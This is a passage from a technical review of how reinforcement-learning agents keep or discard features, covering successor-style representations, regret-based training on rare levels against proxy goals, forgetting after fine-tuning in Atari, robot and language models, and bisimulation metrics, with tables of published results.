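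With a smaller d, z cannot represent every reward. In the column world, if z has 35 numbers, some nonzero pattern of rewards over the 36 combinations produces a z of zero. The designer can add any multiple of that pattern to the reward without changing z or the agent's behaviour. Zheng and colleagues prove that the error in the optimal values can be arbitrarily large for such rewards. With successor features, a person chooses what to leave out, whereas here it is determined by training, without any information about which rewards the designer will care about.

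Training is also unstable, because the policies depend on F and F depends on the policies. Zheng and colleagues avoid this circular dependence with a variant called one-step FB. It learns the successor measure of the fixed policy that collected the data, then improves on that policy once for each new reward. In small test problems, its errors were 100,000 times smaller than those of the standard method. Across ten simulated control domains, two of them image-based, it performed 24% better on new rewards on average. The limit on d still remains, because even a single policy's successor measure needs the full number of dimensions. One round of improvement also may not reach the best policy.

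### One experience, many rewards

*Reward-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (Nauman, Cygan and Abbeel, 2026) takes a less ambitious approach, adding other rewards while the agent learns its main task. Rewards for simulated robots often combine several components, such as forward speed, posture and a penalty for using the motors. The agent collects experience with its normal reward and stores the components separately. It then trains on this experience, keeping the normal reward for about half of the examples and recalculating it for the rest with different weights on the components. The agent receives the weights as an extra input, so it learns a different behaviour for each combination.

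In one version, the researchers multiply each normal weight by a random factor between a quarter and four. This improved performance on the normal reward by about 10% on 23 simulated control tasks, and final performance by about 10% on nine tasks with images. In another version, the alternative rewards come from related tasks, such as standing and walking when the main task is running. On simulated dog tasks, agents trained this way needed 2.3 times less experience to reach 80% performance.

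Agents trained on many tasks experience more kinds of situations and receive more rewards. Nauman and colleagues tested these two effects separately on the dog tasks. Extra rewards helped on their own, as did four times as much experience, including runs from the other tasks. Agents that had both did best. In a separate comparison, agents performed worse when they didn't receive the weights as input, because they had to learn conflicting goals without knowing which one applied.

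Multiplying the weights cannot make the agent learn about the vase, because the vase's weight in the normal reward is zero and stays zero. A related task that penalises breakage would help, but only if the designer has thought of it and the stored experience includes both broken and unbroken vases. Most of the results are also about performance on the normal reward, which can improve without the agent keeping any feature that this reward ignores. The agents did become easier to steer towards related goals. Steering worked better when they also explored with different rewards, although this exploration lowered their performance on the main task.

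### Choosing the levels where the agent does worst

Training on more goals doesn't necessarily prepare an agent for a changed environment. Richens and colleagues combine their theorem with an earlier one to show that adapting to new environments requires strictly more knowledge than pursuing new goals in a familiar environment. Suppose the coin and the lamp always move together. An agent may predict their positions perfectly and achieve every goal it receives without knowing whether the lamp follows the coin or the coin follows the lamp. But it needs to know this to predict whether the coin will move when someone moves the lamp by hand.

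Varied environments can supply the missing experience if the variation separates the right features. Varied layouts, which the diversity hypothesis credits with producing recognisable features, could not teach a CoinRun agent that the coin was the goal. The agent needed levels where the coin was away from the end. Making 2% of the levels like this helped a great deal in CoinRun, but Abdel Sadek and colleagues showed that ordinary training can overlook such levels when they are rare.

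Their remedy is to train on the agent's worst levels instead of the average level. Suppose the coin and the lamp are apart in 2% of corridor episodes. An agent that always follows the lamp has an average regret of only 0.02, but in the episodes where the two are apart, its regret is 1. *Minimax expected regret* looks for the policy π that solves

min over π of max over Λ of G(π; Λ)

where Λ is a distribution over levels and G is the policy's average regret on it. One can picture an adversary that chooses the levels after seeing the policy. Against the lamp-follower, it would always put the coin and the lamp at opposite ends.

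Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that a policy within ε of the best on this measure is also within ε of the best possible return on any mix of levels it may meet later. This holds because the agent can see which level it is in, so one policy could in principle act optimally in all of them and have no regret. A policy within ε of that ideal has a regret of at most ε on the adversary's mix of levels, which is the worst mix for it, so its regret on any other mix is also at most ε. The designer doesn't need to know the proxy goal in advance.

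The guarantee covers only levels that the adversary can choose. It also assumes perfect knowledge of regret, which real methods must estimate. The researchers tested two methods. Prioritized level replay samples levels from the ordinary training set and keeps those with the highest estimated regret for further practice. ACCEL does the same and makes small random changes to the levels it keeps. In the main experiments, these changes could not turn a level where the proxy works into one where it fails.

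Both methods found the rare levels and used them far more often than ordinary training did, with one exception. When the cheese was away from the corner in 1% of training levels, the mouse learned to go to the cheese under every regret-based method but still went to the corner under ordinary training. The strongest combination was ACCEL with exact regret, which the researchers computed by solving each maze. It worked in all three of their environments at every nonzero share of rare levels they tried, down to one in 100,000.

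The exception was Keys and Chests, the maze in which agents had learned to collect keys they didn't need. There, ACCEL did worse than ordinary training when it used a practical estimate of regret. The researchers tried this estimate because the best possible return usually can't be computed outside a small test environment. The estimate is the agent's highest return so far on a level minus its recent average on that level. Suppose the best possible return on a level is 3, but the agent has never earned more than 1 and still earns 1. Its true regret is 2, but the estimate is 0, so the adversary drops a level that the agent badly needs. A high return by luck would raise the estimate, but this is unlikely in mazes with few chests.

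Neither method can train an agent on levels it never finds. When no training level separated the goals, the agents misgeneralized unless the researchers let ACCEL make changes that could create one. A designer therefore needs a generator that can move the coin away from the lamp, even if nobody has thought to ask for that change.

The reward must also be correct in these levels. Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume that it is, but warn that designers may get it wrong in unusual cases. An adversary that searches for high-regret levels would then concentrate training where the reward is least trustworthy.

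## Do features from pretraining survive reinforcement learning?

A designer who can't generate levels with the coin away from the lamp could instead start with a network that has already learned about coins and lamps elsewhere. *Pretraining* means training a network on broad data, such as web images, text or recordings of many games, before it learns the task. *Fine-tuning* is the later training on the task itself. Most pictures of coins on the web contain no lamp, so training a network to describe them favors representing the two separately.

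The agent then starts training in the corridor with an encoder that already represents the coin's position. Keeping or losing this feature doesn't affect the reward. Fine-tuning changes weights that many features share, so it can damage the coin feature as a side effect. Even if the feature stays intact, the later layers may learn to act without it.

### Fifty Atari games and a frozen encoder

The features a network can lose during reinforcement learning depend on how it was pretrained. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating Pre-Training Objectives for Generalization in Vision-Based Reinforcement Learning*, compared many pretraining methods. Each method trained the same 50-layer image-processing network, ResNet-50, on the same 10 million steps from 50 Atari games. The steps came from DQN agents that were still learning, so they included both clumsy and skilful play.

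The methods differed in how much of each recording they used. Some used single images and learned, for example, to fill in hidden parts. Others used video and learned to relate each frame to one shortly after it. Some also used the actions, which they learned to imitate or predict, and the rest used the rewards as well.

The researchers then froze the encoder so that later training could not change it, and trained new layers on top for one game at a time. They used the original 50 games, 10 new games of similar kinds, and 5 games unlike the rest, including arithmetic and Othello. They trained the new layers either to imitate 50,000 frames of expert play or with 50,000 steps of reinforcement learning.

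The table averages the published scores of the methods in each group. A score of 0 matches random play, and 1 matches a trained reference agent. The reference agent is different for the unlike games, so scores are comparable only within a column.

| Data used in pretraining | Same games, imitation | Similar games, imitation | Unlike games, imitation | Same games, RL | Similar games, RL | Unlike games, RL |
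|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (random encoder) | −0.01 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.01 |
| Images | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.31 | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| Video | 0.19 | 0.16 | 0.51 | 0.09 | 0.14 | 0.10 |
| Video and actions | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.46 | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.10 |
| Video, actions and rewards | 0.31 | 0.20 | 0.43 | 0.17 | 0.14 | 0.09 |

Pretraining on images or video helped in all three sets of games. Adding actions and rewards raised scores further on the games used in pretraining, but lowered them on games unlike those when the new layers learned by imitation. Kim and colleagues conclude that fitting rewards produces features specific to the rewarded tasks. However, reward-fitted encoders did far better than a random encoder on the unlike games, so they had also learned much that was useful in other games.

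The pattern is much weaker with reinforcement learning, where all four kinds of pretraining scored about the same on the unlike games. The groups also overlap in the imitation test. Predicting which action links two frames scored 0.53 on the unlike games, close to the best video method's 0.54, even though Rakelly and colleagues proved that this kind of pretraining can lose features. Five games is also a small sample, and in Othello even the random encoder did as well as most of the others.

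Each method had its own weaknesses. Those that learned by filling in hidden parts of an image did relatively badly in games with tiny objects, probably because the hidden area could cover an object completely. Pretraining on more skilful play helped on the original games but not reliably on new ones. The researchers suspect that expert play gives a network too little variety to learn from.

The encoder was frozen, so these results show which features pretraining made available, but not whether those features would survive further training. Kim and colleagues expect that unfreezing the video-trained encoders would raise their scores, but did not test this.

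### What robot training does to a vision-language model

Robot policies test whether pretrained features survive when further training changes the pretrained weights. A *vision-language model* learns from images and text to answer questions about pictures. Engineers turn it into a *vision-language-action model* by fine-tuning it to imitate recorded robot movements. They hope the robot will recognise things that never appear in the robot data.

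Kachaev, Kolosov and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Don't Blind Your VLA* with OpenVLA, a robot policy built on a model called Prismatic. The simulated robot has to put a carrot on the board that shows a named thing, such as a star or a traffic sign. The movements are easy, so most failures should come from failing to match the words to the picture. Prismatic can't move a robot, so the researchers asked it whether it saw the board and where it was. The last column of the table shows a version of OpenVLA fine-tuned with an extra loss, called alignment.

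| What the board shows | Prismatic | OpenVLA | OpenVLA with alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.82 |
| Shape | 0.59 | 0.40 | 0.48 |
| Public information sign | 0.62 | 0.24 | 0.30 |
| Weather symbol | 0.62 | 0.32 | 0.27 |
| Traffic sign | 0.48 | 0.29 | 0.28 |
| Arrow | 0.47 | 0.26 | 0.24 |
| Laundry symbol | 0.37 | 0.30 | 0.29 |
| Odd or even number | 0.45 | 0.43 | 0.42 |

Only knowledge of colour survived completely. Kachaev and colleagues suggest that this is because colour is useful for controlling the robot and is present in the robot data, while the model loses knowledge of things the data leaves out. We would expect this if fine-tuning maintains only the features it uses.

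Lost recognition may not explain the whole drop, because Prismatic answered in words and OpenVLA had to act. A robot that still recognised a weather symbol but no longer connected it with the instruction would also fail. To test the features themselves, the researchers trained a linear probe to sort photographs into 100 categories. It scored 79.88% on OpenVLA as released and 77.48% after further fine-tuning on 1,400 demonstrations. This small loss reflects only the further fine-tuning, not the original step from Prismatic to OpenVLA.

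### Alignment with a frozen teacher

The alignment loss keeps the policy's features close to those of a separate image model, the teacher, whose weights never change. The total loss is

L = L_action − 0.2 · average over j of sim(P(h_j), t_j)

where h_j is the policy's internal vector for patch j of the image, t_j is the teacher's vector for the same patch, and sim measures how closely two vectors point in the same direction. P is a small network that converts h_j to the length of t_j. It works best with fixed random weights. A trainable P can learn to imitate the teacher by itself, which lowers the loss without improving the policy's features.

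With alignment, the probe's accuracy rose to 82.13%, higher than before fine-tuning. The robot's average success rate rose from 0.53 to 0.61 in tests with new objects and instructions, from 0.66 to 0.72 with altered images, and from 0.33 to 0.39 when positions changed. In the board test, however, alignment mainly helped with colours and shapes. The researchers suspect their demonstrations were too few and too similar to restore rarer concepts. A designer therefore can't assume that aligning features on robot images will protect a feature those images never show.

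Freezing the policy's image encoder, which had worked in Atari, led to success rates of only 1% to 5%. Kachaev and colleagues think the frozen features no longer matched the parts of the network that kept changing.

### Blocking the gradient

Driess, Springenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge Insulating Vision-Language-Action Models*, trace much of the damage to the *action expert*, a smaller network that many robot policies add to turn the pretrained model's features into smooth movements. It starts with random weights, so its early errors mostly reflect its own lack of training. Ordinary training still propagates those errors back into the pretrained model and changes its features.

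Their remedy, *knowledge insulation*, prevents the action expert's errors from changing the pretrained model. The action expert receives sg(z), where z is the pretrained model's features and sg ("stop gradient") leaves their values unchanged but blocks gradients from flowing back. To learn about robots, the pretrained model is trained directly to predict a coarser encoding of the same movements, much as it predicts words. It also continues to train on ordinary images and text.

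The researchers compared this with π0, an earlier policy whose action expert does change the pretrained model. When told to put a spoon in a bin, π0 picked up a piece of rubbish instead. It also needed 7.5 times as many training steps to clear a table about as well as the insulated policy. The difference was less clear on a public set of tabletop tasks, where the insulated policy scored 0.55 and π0 scored 0.49, each with an uncertainty of 0.09.

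Blocking the gradient made robots follow instructions better, but so did continuing to train on images and text, even without the block. This training was particularly important for objects the robot had never handled. Robots scored 0% when the whole pretrained model was frozen, because its features were not enough to control a robot. Kim and colleagues' frozen encoder, by contrast, had at least been trained on Atari images.

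Robots trained with insulation still sometimes ignore instructions, which Driess and colleagues attribute to correlations in the training data. If one action is nearly always right for a given scene, the policy can succeed without using the instruction, even if the pretrained model understands it well.

Researchers disagree about how serious forgetting is in robot policies. *Bring Back Language to Actions* (2026) describes robot fine-tuning as largely destroying the original vision-language abilities, and tries to restore them afterwards by merging weights without further training. *Pretrained Vision-Language-Action Models are Surprisingly Resistant to Forgetting in Continual Learning* (2026) reaches a more hopeful conclusion about policies that learn one task after another. Both could be right, since a robot might keep its earlier skills but lose symbols it never had to use. The review *What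 Transfers in Robot Learning?* (2026) says there is only thin evidence on whether web knowledge survives, and considers knowledge insulation the clearest controlled result.

### Why reinforcement learning may forget less

The robot policies in these experiments learned by imitation, which is a form of *supervised fine-tuning*. In supervised fine-tuning, a model learns to reproduce answers or actions that someone else supplies. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own answers, and training makes the successful ones more likely. Researchers call this *on-policy* training because the examples come from the model's current policy.

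Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, compared reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning on a language model with 3 billion parameters. They trained it on maths, science questions or tool use, then tested unrelated abilities such as coding and general knowledge. They also trained OpenVLA to pick up a can and tested whether it could still open and close drawers. Across dozens of training settings, reinforcement learning improved the new skill with little loss of other abilities. Supervised fine-tuning reached similar scores on the new task only with greater loss of the old abilities.

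The researchers looked for a measurement that would predict the loss. The best was the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the original policy π₀ and the fine-tuned policy π, on prompts x from the new task:

KL(π₀ ‖ π) = average over x of Σ_y π₀(y | x) · log( π₀(y | x) / π(y | x) )

where y runs over the possible answers. It is zero if the two policies give the same probabilities and grows as they diverge. In a small image task, it accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting, and in the language models for 71%. Changes in the network's internal activations accounted for only 52% to 55% in the image task. How far the features move is therefore a poor guide to how much ability the model loses.

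On-policy training tends to keep this divergence small. Suppose a question has two correct answers, A and B, and the model initially gives A with probability 0.6, B with probability 0.1 and a wrong answer with probability 0.3. One policy that is always correct removes the wrong answers and rescales the rest, giving A with probability 0.86 and B with probability 0.14. The divergence from this policy to the old one is log₂(1/0.7), or 0.5 bits. Another always-correct policy gives B every time, which the model learns to do if a supervised data set always uses B. The divergence from that policy to the old one is log₂(1/0.1), or 3.3 bits. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, reinforcement learning with a right-or-wrong reward converges to the always-correct policy with the smallest such divergence.

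They also checked that the answers used for training mattered more than the algorithm. In the image task, they calculated the correct labels that would change the model least. Supervised training on these labels caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning. In another test, training only on the model's own correct answers preserved about as much as training that also penalised its wrong answers, so the benefit came from using the model's own answers.

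This is encouraging for features that do not affect the reward, because a small change in behaviour leaves less opportunity for accidental damage. But Shenfeld and colleagues do not know why a larger divergence disrupts old abilities, and they measure divergence only on the new task. In the corridor, a coin-follower and a lamp-follower behave identically in every training episode, so they are equally far from the original policy. A preference for small changes on those episodes therefore does not determine which one the agent becomes.

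### Is supervised training just badly tuned?

Chen, Razin and colleagues (*Retaining by Doing*, 2025) found the same advantage for reinforcement learning in Llama and Qwen language models of up to 8 billion parameters. They too attribute it to on-policy data. Supervised training still caused forgetting when the model had produced all the answers before training, but it caused much less when the model produced new answers at the start of each pass through the data.

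Chen and colleagues show a limit to their explanation, using bell curves to represent old and new abilities. If the model is a single curve, it has to move away from the old ability to reach the new one. In that case, reinforcement learning lost slightly more of the old ability than supervised training did (0.70 compared with 0.64) at the same level of success on the new one. If the model has a separate curve for the new ability, reinforcement learning can move that curve and leave the old one largely in place, while supervised training draws probability away from the old curve. They argue that real language models are more like the second case.

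*Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (2026) shows in a simple linear model that supervised training can disturb old predictions by fitting the style of the new answers, even if every answer is correct. As a remedy for forgetting, *On-Policy Replay for Continual Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) mixes the model's own successful answers to old prompts into the training data. Replaying the model's unsuccessful answers worked worse than replaying ordinary old examples, so the quality of the answers matters as well as their origin.

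The strongest challenge comes from *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, in which Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026) argue that earlier comparisons used settings that made supervised training look worse than it is. With a lower learning rate and smaller batches, a model they trained to use tools scored only 1.03 percentage points lower on the new task and retained 9.27 points more on its old abilities. They also repeated the case in which Chen and colleagues had seen supervised training cause the most forgetting. With different settings, supervised training matched reinforcement learning on the new task, and the model lost essentially nothing elsewhere.

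That is their only direct comparison with reinforcement learning. Most of their experiments use *self-distillation*, an on-policy method in which a copy of the model is given the correct answer and guides the model's own attempts. The table shows the results, in percentage points, when they chose settings based on both learning and retention.

| New task and method | Gain on the new task | Loss on old abilities |
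|---|---|---|
| Science, supervised | 34.6 | 1.4 |
| Science, self-distillation | 37.0 | 3.2 |
| Bar exam, supervised | 23.3 | 9.9 |
| Bar exam, self-distillation | 26.7 | 5.4 |

Self-distillation did better on the bar exam and tolerated a wider range of settings, but it too could cause severe forgetting if the researchers chose settings only by performance on the new task. On-policy training evidently isn't necessary for retention, though it may make accidental forgetting less likely. Shenfeld and colleagues had varied their settings widely, so poor tuning may not explain their whole result.

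Careful tuning also requires the designer to test old abilities. Joshi and colleagues found that three well-chosen tests could replace all nine of theirs, because most abilities declined together. But they found no warning sign in the training statistics, so a feature that declined on its own could disappear unnoticed.

### Lost knowledge or lost use?

A low score after fine-tuning can mean that the model has lost a feature or has only stopped using it. *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models* (2025) describes a model whose accuracy on an old task fell from nearly 100% to about 10% within 150 steps of training on a new one. The researchers then retrained it briefly on half of the old examples and tested it on the other half. The retraining could not have taught it the answers to the test questions, so they attribute its recovery to knowledge that had survived. *When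 Forgetting is not Catastrophic* (2026) adds that a different prompt can sometimes restore a lost ability, so a single accuracy score can't distinguish erased knowledge from hidden knowledge.

Joshi and colleagues' results suggest the same thing. Most of the losses were in tasks where the model had to write something, such as code or a solution to a maths problem, while multiple-choice scores stayed comparatively stable. The model may still have known the material but become worse at producing it. However, the two formats covered different subjects, and the researchers suggest comparing them on the same abilities.

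Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?*, looked inside the models. They trained one copy of each base model with supervised fine-tuning and another with reinforcement learning, using the same data. To compare their features, they used a *sparse crosscoder*, which extends the sparse autoencoder by describing the activations of several models with one shared list of features. For each feature, it learns a vector of weights for each model. The relative size of these vectors,

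size in tuned model / (size in base model + size in tuned model)

is near 0.5 for a feature that both models share and near 1 for one that only the tuned model has.

Most features were shared after either kind of training. Supervised training quickly added many specialised features, while reinforcement learning made smaller, more gradual changes. Scores on two general tests differed more sharply. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

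| Model and test | Base model | Supervised | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, common sense | 77.6 | 30.1 | 76.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, science | 86.9 | 79.4 | 90.7 |
| Qwen3-4B, common sense | 20.1 | 19.6 | 50.5 |
| Qwen3-4B, science | 78.5 | 51.8 | 89.5 |

Joshi and colleagues' criticism may apply here too, because gentler supervised training might have preserved more. But retention alone doesn't easily explain Qwen3-4B's gain in common sense, because the base model scored no better than guessing among five options. Reinforcement learning probably helped the model use knowledge it already had.

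An intervention by Shi and colleagues supports this interpretation. They found a small set of features that were more active in the reinforcement-trained model on questions that only this model answered correctly. Disabling these features lowered the reinforcement-trained model's scores on several kinds of task. Strengthening them in the base model raised its scores, so pretraining had already supplied features that the base model was not fully using.

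Reinforcement learning can also worsen how a model uses a feature. Yang and colleagues' language model kept its mathematical ability but often searched the web needlessly because of an irrelevant tag. Old preferences can survive just as old knowledge can, as they did in Brown and Young's small agents, so a pretrained model may also carry a proxy goal into reinforcement learning.

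## When is it better for an agent to discard information?

Keeping every feature that pretraining supplies has drawbacks. A driving network that records the shape of every cloud has less capacity left to represent other cars, and each extra detail is one more thing the agent can wrongly rely on. *Towards Robust Bisimulation Metric Learning* (Kemertas and Aumentado-Armstrong, 2021) gives the example of a robot pouring coffee. Clutter on the counter hardly affects the right action, and the robot should treat two mugs with slightly different patterns in nearly the same way. An over-specific representation mixes such details with the features that matter, so the agent can fail when only the details change.

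The problem is easy to miss in simulated games. Zhang, McAllister and colleagues (2020) point out in *Learning Invariant Representations for Reinforcement Learning without Reconstruction* that almost any change on an Atari screen is likely to matter, while most of what a self-driving car's cameras record is irrelevant to driving.

### Memorising the training levels

An agent can learn to recognise each training level and recall what worked there, which earns full reward in training but does not help in new levels. Garcin and colleagues give a limit on how much an agent can lose in this way. Let |L| be the number of training levels and I(Z_A; L) the information that the actor's representation Z_A gives about which of them the agent is in. Then

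average return in training levels − average return in all levels ≤ √( (2D² / |L|) · I(Z_A; L) )

where D is the width of the range in which returns can lie. The proof starts from an earlier bound that uses the information in the policy. Since the actor computes its policy from Z_A, the policy can't reveal more about the level than Z_A does.

If the actor's representation contains no information about which level the agent is in, the agent does at least as well in new levels as in the training levels, on average. With 200 training levels and returns that span a range of 1, an actor whose representation identifies the level exactly could score up to 0.23 lower in new levels than in training. If the representation contains only one bit about the level, the drop could be up to 0.08. With 100,000 training levels, the drop is at most 0.015 even if the representation identifies the level exactly.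 The case for discarding information is therefore strongest when there are few training levels.

An agent that ignores its observations entirely does equally badly on training levels and new ones, so a small gap in performance between them doesn't show that an agent is good. The bound applies only when new levels come from the same distribution as the training levels, so it doesn't cover corridors where the coin and the lamp are in different places.

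### An inspector with two internal states

Garcin and colleagues use the example of an agent inspecting parts on an assembly line to show what an actor can forget. The agent accepts or rejects each part, and each level sets the parts' specifications, number and order. The agent gets a higher reward for correct decisions than for mistakes, and the episode ends if it accepts a defective part.

The ideal actor needs only two internal states, one for parts to accept and one for parts to reject. Once the encoder has determined whether a part is defective, the actor doesn't need the part's shape or the number of parts on the line. An actor that kept these details could learn to recognise level 1 by its three parts and reject the triangle there, but this rule fails in other levels.

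The ideal critic must predict total future reward, which depends on how many parts remain. It needs a separate state for each possible value, but these states don't encode whether the current part is defective. An actor limited to the critic's representation could do no better than reject every part, which at least keeps the episode going. A shared encoder with limited capacity may therefore help one head but hurt the other.

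The researchers compared shared and separate encoders on the Procgen games, and their results fit this division of labour. The table shows how much the information in each representation changed when PPO agents used separate encoders.

| What the representation gives information about | Actor | Critic |
|---|---|---|
| Which training level the agent is in | −20% | +35% |
| The value of the state | +37% | +41% |
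| Which action the agent took between two successive steps | +23% | −48% |
| Whether two representations come from successive steps | −96% | +324% |

The actor's representation lost almost all information about which states follow which. The assembly line is similar, since knowing that one part is defective does not help predict the next. Agents with separate encoders also outperformed shared-encoder agents that had four times as many parameters.

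It is surprising that the actor came to hold more information about value, because the separate actor was never trained to predict it. This probably happened because the critic influences which actions the agent learns, and so which situations it meets. The agent's observations came to contain more information about value, and the actor's encoder passed on about the same share of it as before.

These results suggest that extra predictive features are better suited to the critic's encoder than to the actor's. But the critic doesn't choose actions, so a feature stored only there can't help the trained agent when the goal changes. Extra training signals for the critic also have side effects. One signal that arranged the critic's representation by differences in value made PPO perform worse, apparently because it changed what data the agent collected.

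The actor can keep more information than the two-state inspector does, though. Altering the training images at random improved all three algorithms that Garcin and colleagues tested. Training the actor's encoder to predict the environment's dynamics helped the two algorithms that use large, varied batches, but not PPO. The researchers suggest that which quantity the actor's encoder learns about matters less than whether the information holds across levels. A coin's position can meet that standard, because an agent can use it in the same way in every level. A designer could also keep the remaining features in a separate network and retrain the actor on them when the goal changes, but Garcin and colleagues did not test this.

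### Merging states that behave alike

An agent needs some rule for deciding what to discard. *Bisimulation*, the strictest abstraction in the hierarchy, requires merged states to match exactly in their rewards and in their chances of reaching each group. Even a tiny difference keeps two states apart, so researchers often replace this yes-or-no rule with a distance, the *bisimulation metric*:

d(s, u) = max over actions a of [ (1 − c)·|R(s, a) − R(u, a)| + c·W(P(s, a), P(u, a)) ]

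Here s and u are two states, R is the reward, P(s, a) is the distribution of next states after taking action a in state s, and c, between 0 and 1, sets how much the future counts. W is the Wasserstein or "earth mover's" distance, the least work needed to turn one distribution into the other, where the work of moving probability between two states is the amount moved times the distance d between them. Since d appears on both sides, we compute it by starting with all distances at zero and applying the formula repeatedly until they stop changing.

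In the column world, the agent earns 1 for stepping from the middle column into the right one. With c set to 0.5, the distance is 0.75 between the left and middle columns, 0.5 between the middle and right, and 0.375 between the left and right. Two cells in the same column have a distance of 0, so the metric discards the row.

Zhang and colleagues turned this idea into a training method called deep bisimulation for control, or DBC. Taking the maximum over all actions is impractical with images, so DBC compares states under the agent's current policy. It encodes two observations as z_i and z_j and trains the encoder to minimise

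( ‖z_i − z_j‖ − |r_i − r_j| − γ·W(P̂_i, P̂_j) )²

where r_i and r_j are the rewards, and P̂_i and P̂_j are a learned model's predictions of the next representations. The distance between two representations thus comes to match the difference in their rewards and futures. Soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard algorithm for controlling robots, learns the policy from these representations, and its critic's error also trains the encoder.

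The researchers tested DBC on simulated robots in front of plain backgrounds, moving circles and natural videos. On plain backgrounds, a method that reconstructs images generally did best. When circles appeared, DBC kept its performance while the other methods began to decline. With videos, DBC did substantially better than the others. An agent trained with circles also coped with videos it had never seen.

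In a simulated highway task with 20 other vehicles, DBC drove 179 metres on average, compared with 123 for SAC alone and 107 for DeepMDP, a method that predicts rewards and its own next representation. DBC's overall score was 46.8% better than the next best method's. However, DeepMDP's crashes were milder, and each method had only three runs.

A much larger comparison casts doubt on how much of this success comes from the metric. *Understanding Behavioral Metric Learning* (Luo, Ni and colleagues, 2025) tested five methods of this type across 370 combinations of task and noise. DBC consistently did worst, while SAC and DeepMDP, which learn no such metric, did well. Greyscale video backgrounds, the usual test of robustness, were little harder than plain ones. An encoder trained on the metric alone filtered out some noise, but less than one trained to predict its own next representation. Ordinary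 design choices also had large effects. On one difficult task, adding layer normalisation, a standard rescaling step, raised DeepMDP's score from 168 to 926 out of 1,000.

### When rewards are too rare to compare states

A metric built from rewards has little to work with when rewards are rare. Kemertas and Aumentado-Armstrong prove that, under a fixed policy,

largest distance between two states ≤ c_R / (1 − c_T) · (largest difference in reward between two states)

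where c_R and c_T are the weights of the reward and the future. Until the agent finds its first reward, the right-hand side is zero, so an encoder that follows the metric perfectly gives every state the same vector. An actor that depends on this encoder then can't behave differently in different places, which makes the first reward even harder to find.

If the environment has no randomness, average distances and average reward differences are related by the same factor. Suppose c_R is 1, c_T is 0.5, and 1% of the states the agent visits give a reward of 1. Two randomly chosen states differ in reward about 2% of the time, so their average distance is only 0.04. If half of the visited states gave the reward, the average distance would be 1. The original metric accounts for every action, even those the agent never takes, so it doesn't collapse merely because the current policy finds no reward.

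The researchers tested DBC on a pole-balancing task that gave rewards only when the pole was almost exactly upright. SAC solved the task but DBC failed. DBC's representations grew without limit instead of shrinking to a point, and limiting their length fixed this. When the researchers added irrelevant random numbers to the observations, SAC failed too, but a repaired version of DBC still solved the task.

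The full repair also rewards the agent for reaching places where its predictions fail, and trains the encoder to infer which action the agent took. Neither signal requires the task's reward, so a method designed to keep only what affects reward needed other signals to work when reward was rare. Kemertas and Aumentado-Armstrong warn that discarding information that seems unrelated to the task could lead to unsafe decisions in unfamiliar situations.

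Researchers are still trying to prevent the collapse. In *Task-Aware Exploration via a Predictive Bisimulation Metric*, Liang, Liu and colleagues (2026) replace the actual rewards in the metric with random samples from a reward predictor. The samples vary even when the true reward is always zero, so the distances between states stay positive. But random variation alone doesn't indicate which states the agent will need to tell apart.

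### Hiding the background

A designer can also remove details before the image reaches the network. *Deep Reinforcement Learning via Object-Centric Attention* (Blüml, Derstroff and colleagues, 2025) introduces OCCAM, a method that detects the objects in an Atari game and blanks out everything else. One version keeps the objects' appearance, another replaces them with white boxes, and a third puts each kind of object in a separate black-and-white image. The researchers trained PPO agents on the ordinary games, then tested them on altered versions without further training.

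| Game | Ordinary images | Objects only | White boxes | One image per kind of object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 21 | 21 | 21 | 21 |
| Pong, opponent sometimes stands still | −4 | 20 | 11 | 12 |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 3,174 | 5,880 | 4,833 | 7,188 |
| Riverraid | 7,849 | 7,939 | 8,077 | 7,954 |
| Riverraid, different river | 6,689 | 2,904 | 2,705 | 2,932 |

In the altered Pong, the opponent stops moving while the ball travels towards the agent, so agents that follow the opponent's paddle instead of the ball lose. OCCAM greatly reduced this failure, although it left the opponent's paddle in the image. Blüml and colleagues think that showing only objects to a network that processes nearby pixels together makes it easier to learn how the ball and the agent's own paddle interact. Discarding the background is not enough by itself. An agent that received a list of the objects' properties instead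 of an image lost the altered game 21–0.

Riverraid illustrates the danger. The player flies along a river, which OCCAM treats as background and removes. Although the river matters to the goal, removing it did no harm in the ordinary game, where an agent could learn the river's course through practice. When the researchers changed the course, agents with masked images lost about 63% or more of their score, compared with 15% for agents with ordinary images.

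### Two designers with the same training data

Suppose one designer wants an agent to reach a coin and another wants it to reach a lamp. Both build the same corridor, put the coin and the lamp at the same end, and give the same rewards. Any training method receives identical data from both, so it produces the same agent, or the same mix of agents if training involves chance. If the agent goes to the coin with probability p when the two objects are placed apart, it succeeds with probability p for the first designer and at most 1 − p for the second, so no method can have a success rate above 50% for both.

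The same argument applies to discarding features. A vase in the corridor is goal-relevant to the owner of the house but a nuisance feature to a demolition crew. If both reward only the coin, a method that discards the vase for the crew also discards it for the owner. Luo and colleagues could measure how well an encoder removes noise because they had added the noise themselves.

*ZIN* (Lin, Tan and colleagues, 2022) proves a similar result for supervised learning. It considers data from several environments, in which some features keep a stable relationship with the correct label and others don't. Its example has two binary features and pools data from two environments. In the pooled data, the first feature matches the label in 75% of cases and the second in 85%. In one account of where the data came from, the first feature's reliability is 75% in both environments, while the second's is 80%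 in one and 90% in the other. In the other account, the second feature's reliability is 85% in both environments, while the first's is 80% in one and 70% in the other. Both accounts give exactly the same pooled data, but a learner should rely on the first feature if the first account is true and on the second feature if the second is. The paper proves that such alternative accounts exist in general, so pooled data alone can't identify the stable features.

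They demonstrated this with pictures of the digits 0 and 1 in red or green. Shape was the stable feature in one data set and colour in the other. In the test data, the unstable feature matched the label only 10% of the time.

| Training method | Uses environment labels? | Accuracy when shape is stable | Accuracy when colour is stable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | No | 14.5% | 80.1% |
| EIIL, which guesses the environments | No | 67.2% | 17.8% |
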